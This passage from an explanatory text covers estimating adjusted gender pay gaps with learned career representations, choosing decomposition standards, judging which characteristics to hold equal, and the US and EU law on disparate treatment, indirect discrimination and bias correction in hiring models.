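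To judge which values are plausible, the analyst can delete some known information and measure how much worse the model predicts. In the wage survey, a version of CAREER without any job before the current one had an R² of 0.454 for pay, compared with 0.515 for the full version. The variation explained by adding the earlier jobs is therefore equal to (0.515 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.515), or about 13%, of the variation that the full version leaves unexplained. The analyst then has to judge whether the information CAREER discards could matter as much as those earlier jobs, or only a small fraction as much. The analyst can't determine this from the data, but the benchmark makes the assumption explicit.

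Aradillas Fernández and colleagues applied their methods to 186,335 weekly price changes for clothing and shoes on Amazon. They estimated how a product's sales ranking responds to its price, controlling for its description, photographs and listed attributes. The three approaches gave estimates of −1.129, −1.129 and −1.146, with standard errors of about 0.02. They treated −0.605 as the threshold below which a price rise reduces sales more than proportionally. The upper confidence bound would reach that threshold only if lost information accounted for about 13% of the remaining variation in the outcome and 13% of the variation in the weights.

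For comparison, deleting the photographs and attributes accounted for only 0.2% and 1.8%. That benchmark was available for only one of the three main analyses, because in the other two the weights fitted slightly better without the deleted information. The application was also easy, since even the untuned representations gave estimates between −1.137 and −1.167. Career history matters much more for pay than photographs did for sales rankings, so a pay gap is likely to be more sensitive to what the representation discards.

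### A workflow for an analyst

An analyst measuring a pay gap could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which characteristics the comparison should hold fixed. Delete names, pronouns and other direct cues to gender from the input, and keep the career information.
2. Choose a pretrained model, and decide in advance how to tune it. If the sample is large enough, set aside part of it for tuning.
3. Tune one representation for pay and another for the weights, or a single representation on both losses after scaling them. Do not add a penalty on group information.
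4. Check the propensities. If some people have no close counterparts in the other group, drop them and report how many remain and who they are.
5. Fit the pay model and the weights with cross-fitting. Put all of a person's survey years in the same fold, as Aradillas Fernández and colleagues did with the weekly records of each product, so that no model makes predictions for someone it has already seen.
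6. Estimate the gap with double machine learning, and calculate standard errors that allow for repeated observations of the same person.
7. Repeat the tuning with different random seeds and at least one other objective. If the estimates differ by more than their standard errors suggest, report the whole range.
8. Delete a known part of the career history to calibrate the sensitivity analysis, and report how strong the lost information would have to be to change the conclusion.

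## What a fairness claim or an adjusted gap can establish

Even a precise estimate of an unexplained pay gap does not show what causes it. In the American survey, women's pay was estimated at 90% to 93% of the pay of men with the same recorded career. Vafa, Blei and Athey warn in *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers* that the remaining 7% to 10% should not be read as the effect of discrimination, because their decompositions are descriptive and do not measure it.

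### Discrimination can affect both parts of a gap

The unexplained part of a pay gap can overstate discrimination because surveys miss some of what affects pay. *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity* (2018) notes that unmeasured differences in productivity could account for the unexplained part, and *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) found omitted variable bias in estimates that use only the standard variables. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021) used data on 1.7 million employees in Switzerland that lacked their actual work experience. Women have less experience on average, so the estimates count some of its effect on pay as unexplained. Full career histories reduce this problem but don't solve it, because two people with the job code "manager" may do quite different work.

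The explained part of a gap can also contain discrimination. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and pays every manager 30 and everyone else 20. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women are managers, men average 26 and women 24. Job type explains the whole difference, so the unexplained gap is zero. But if the firm promoted men ahead of equally good women, the whole difference may be due to discrimination.

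*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a distinction by Bohren, Hull and Imas that fits this example. *Direct discrimination* means treating people differently although they have the same characteristics at the time of the decision. *Systemic discrimination* is the difference between total and direct discrimination. It can come from discrimination earlier in life or in other areas, which may have shaped people's characteristics. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimated that direct racial discrimination lowered earnings by $2,230 a year in one dataset, while the total effect was $3,740. An analysis that held background characteristics equal would have missed about 40% of the total. The estimate assumes that both racial groups started with equal potential.

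Much of the explained part of a pay gap can build up during a career. Vafa and colleagues compared workers aged 25 to 35 with the same people 12 years later, including only those who worked full-time at both points. The gap in log pay widened by 0.049, and changes in recorded careers explained 0.032 of that. Women and men with the same starting history moved into different jobs, which added 0.124 to the explained change, while differences in their starting histories subtracted 0.091. The decomposition counts all of these moves as explained, although employers' promotion decisions, childcare or personal preference may have caused some of them.

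### Who is missing from the comparison

Pay surveys measure the pay of people who have jobs. Vafa and colleagues kept only people who had worked for at least 26 weeks. Suppose every man in an occupation would earn 30, half the women would earn 29 and the other half would earn 21. If everyone works, women earn 5 less on average. If the women who would earn 21 don't work, the measured gap falls to 1, although no employer has raised anyone's pay.

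Trimming for overlap removes more people. In the Swiss data, 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector lacked a comparable man on at least one recorded characteristic. Strittmatter and Wunsch kept the list of characteristics fixed and found that requiring closer matches, modelling pay more flexibly and using less restrictive estimators lowered the unexplained gap by up to 50%.

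Trimming can shrink the estimated gap without making it more accurate for all women. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, point out that dropping women without male counterparts amounts to assuming they face no discrimination. The alternative is to state that the estimate covers a narrower population.

### The choice of a standard for fair pay

A decomposition also needs a standard, meaning the pay that people would receive if employers valued everyone's characteristics equally. Suppose now that women in the earlier pay example earn 26 in high-paid jobs and 20, the same as men, in low-paid ones. The raw gap is then −3.6. The table shows how the gap divides under four standards.

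| Standard | Standard pay, high-paid jobs | Explained part | Unexplained gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men's pay | 30 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Women's pay | 26 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Midpoint of men's and women's pay | 28 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Average pay of everyone in each type of job | 28.4 | −1.7 | −1.9 |

All four calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about pay in a labour market without discrimination. Flachaire and Picard explain that using men's pay as the standard fits a market where employers underpay women, while using women's pay fits one where employers overpay men. The economist David Neumark proposed the last standard in 1988 for a market where employers do both.

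Neumark's standard can be misleading when the characteristics predict gender well. If the pay gap is the same for everyone, the unexplained gap under this standard is the pay gap times 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance in gender that the characteristics explain. In the original pay example, women earned 1 less than men in both types of job. Controlling for job type gives an R² of 0.04 and an unexplained gap of 0.96. Adding the hobby that 95% of women and 5% of men list raises R² to 0.81 and shrinks the unexplained gap to 0.19, even though the hobby has no effect on pay. With men's pay as the standard, the unexplained gap would still be 1.

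A representation that has learned to predict gender can cause the same shrinkage. Flachaire and Picard recommend that anyone who uses Neumark's standard report R² and leave out characteristics that predict the group but have no bearing on pay. The shrinkage is not a general rule, because if the gap varies between people, Neumark's standard can give a larger unexplained gap than using men's or women's pay as the standard would.

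### Which characteristics to hold equal

Choosing which characteristics to hold equal takes a judgement about fairness as well as statistics. Under the principle of equal pay for equal work, analysts hold everything relevant to the job equal, including seniority and past jobs. Strittmatter and Wunsch describe the result as informative about that principle, taking people's choices as given. On a broader view, unequal access to those jobs is part of the injustice, so holding them equal removes that part from the measurement.

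Health researchers have developed this debate furthest. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a characteristic *allowable* if differences due to it are fair, so that an analyst may adjust for it. He considers three grounds for that judgement:

- **Whether society can change it or respond to it.** Analysts often adjust for age because nobody can change it. Critics reply that medicine can still respond to the needs of different ages. Jackson's example is blood pressure, which is harder to control in older people. Black patients in the United States are younger on average than white patients, so failing to adjust for age would conceal unjust differences.
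- **What ought to govern the decision.** Treatment should depend on medical need, but not on education or private insurance. A study of unequal treatment should therefore adjust for diabetes and leave differences due to insurance in the disparity.
- **What the measure is for.** If a regulator ranks clinics without adjusting for patients' existing conditions, clinics may avoid patients with complex needs.

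In studies of pay, these grounds can support adjusting for a characteristic in one study but not in another. An audit of one employer might adjust for education, which the employer did not control, but not for promotions, which it did control. A study of the whole economy might adjust for neither.

*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) warns that adjusting for non-allowable characteristics conceals inequality. Researchers may still need those characteristics to estimate what an intervention would achieve, so the paper uses them to control for confounding but not to define the disparity. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) takes a similar approach. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) instead examines how a treatment contributes to a disparity, for instance because selection into the treatment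 differs between groups.

These judgements are harder to apply to a learned representation, because it mixes promotions, career breaks and occupations in a single vector. An analyst can't then adjust for some of them and leave out the rest, so they have to make that decision when choosing the model's input. Where people reasonably disagree about what to include, the analyst can estimate the gap with several versions of the input and report each estimate with the justification for that version.

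### Claims that a model does not know or use a group

A model can treat groups differently without receiving anyone's sex or race, although developers sometimes cite the absence of these labels in a model's defence. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined methods that use group labels during training to equalise selection rates but withhold them when the model makes decisions. If the other features X determine the group A exactly, so that A = a(X), the model can compute any rule f(X, A) as f(X, a(X)), including one that treats the groups differently.

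If the other features reveal the group only partly, the model may rely on irrelevant proxies. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. One of these training methods nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted some less experienced long-haired men.

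They found a milder version of this in real applications to a master's programme, after adding artificial bias against women to the past decisions. Equalising selection rates turned 43 acceptances into rejections, five of them for women whose other characteristics resembled men's.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity is to set a separate threshold for each group. This preserves the ranking within each group but requires openly using group membership in the decision.

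Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that neural networks can learn on their own to apply something close to a separate threshold for each group. They trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores. They then trained linear probes to predict group membership from the last layer. Probes were more accurate when the penalty was stronger in 71 of 72 combinations of task and group, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. In one case, the probe's accuracy on gender rose by more than eight percentage points to 98%.

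High decodability alone does not show that a model treats the groups differently, as Parikh and colleagues stress. Lohaus and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the decisions with an explicit formula:

adjusted score = s(x) + a₁ · Â(x) + a₂

Here s(x) is an ordinary score for the task, and Â(x) is a guess at the person's group, close to 0 or 1. If a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = −0.3, a person with an ordinary score of 0.1 gets 0.3 if they are in group 1 and −0.2 if they are in group 0. With a threshold of zero, the model accepts them in group 1 and rejects them in group 0. In the main example, which predicted whether a face was attractive, this formula matched the penalised network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of the network did.

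The researchers then replaced each person's Â(x) with a typical value for the other group. In the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining from a different random start changed about 7%. Where the penalty had barely reduced the disparity, few decisions changed, and the test could not establish different treatment.

These networks had a penalty on their output, not on group information in the representation. Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that remove such information, and they do not expect those methods to give the same result. The choice of method matters because aligning only the final score reduces accuracy less than aligning the representation, but still lets the network rely on group membership.

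Removing group membership does not rule out different treatment either. As in the earlier loan example, when outcome rates differ between groups, a useful model can only satisfy marginal invariance by using group information to treat equally qualified people differently. A model may therefore take account of sex even though its final representation does not reveal it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

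Legal tests concern decisions and the reasons for them. In American employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, either open or through a proxy. Disparate impact is the unjustified harm that an apparently neutral practice does to a protected group. If a worker shows that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Unequal selection rates can therefore start a case, but they are not enough to show that the employer broke the law.

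The two rules can conflict. An employer may want to adjust a model to avoid disparate impact, but a 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using separate thresholds for each group is therefore the legally riskiest way to achieve parity, although it is also the most accurate.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that imitates separate thresholds for each group may also be unlawful, because courts can infer intent when people in similar situations receive systematically different treatment. Other scholars disagree about what the law allows. Kroll and colleagues consider it safer to build fairness into a system's design than to adjust scores afterwards. Hellman argues that using a protected attribute in a decision is sometimes acceptable, since liability depends on intent. Bent argues that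 combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently. An employer might reply that the unadjusted score came from biased data, so two people with the same score were not in similar situations.

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. Neither step amended Title VII, which allows workers to bring disparate-impact claims themselves. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A man who claims he lost a job because of a parity adjustment therefore faces the same standard as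 a woman would.

### Indirect discrimination and sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's closest equivalent to disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*. Under the EU's equality directives, this occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law is more permissive than American law about correcting such disadvantages.

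Finding and correcting bias usually requires data on group membership, which data protection law restricts. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

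The special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary data protection rules. The permission also does not settle whether a particular correction is lawful under equality law.

The deletion rule suits a linear projection better than separate thresholds. The projection needs group labels only while the developer fits and tests it, whereas separate thresholds need each person's group at every decision. Later audits of either method need labels again.

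The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for these rules on recruitment tools. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest and extending the permission in Article 10(5) to other AI systems. A provider should therefore check which version is in force before relying on that permission.

### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
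|---|---|---|
| The representation contains no usable information about the group | Several kinds of new probe, tested on new people, with confidence intervals; even these cannot prove complete removal | An adversary that failed during training |
| The model does not treat people differently by group | Tests that change the group signal, including proxies, and compare decisions | The absence of a group label in the input |
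| Changing a name does not change the decision | Paired applications in the format and prompt used in practice | An average gap near zero, which can hide changes in both directions |
| Selection rates are equal | Rates for each group among the people the system will assess | Parity in an older or different population |
| Error rates are equal | True and false positive rates for each group, with trustworthy outcome labels | Equal overall accuracy |
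| A score means the same in every group | Observed outcome rates at each score, by group | Equal average scores |
| Removal does not reduce accuracy | Accuracy for each group at several removal strengths | Overall accuracy at one setting |
| Women earn a certain percentage less than men with the same career | The characteristics held equal, the standard used, the people excluded, and a sensitivity analysis | A model that predicts pay well |
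| Discrimination causes the gap | Evidence about unmeasured factors, entry into work, and how employers made their decisions | An unexplained gap |
| Pay is fair because characteristics explain the gap | Evidence that people had fair access to those jobs and qualifications | An unexplained gap of zero |
| The system is lawful | The facts of its use, the reasons for its design, its justification and the available alternatives, under current local law | Passing a statistical fairness test |
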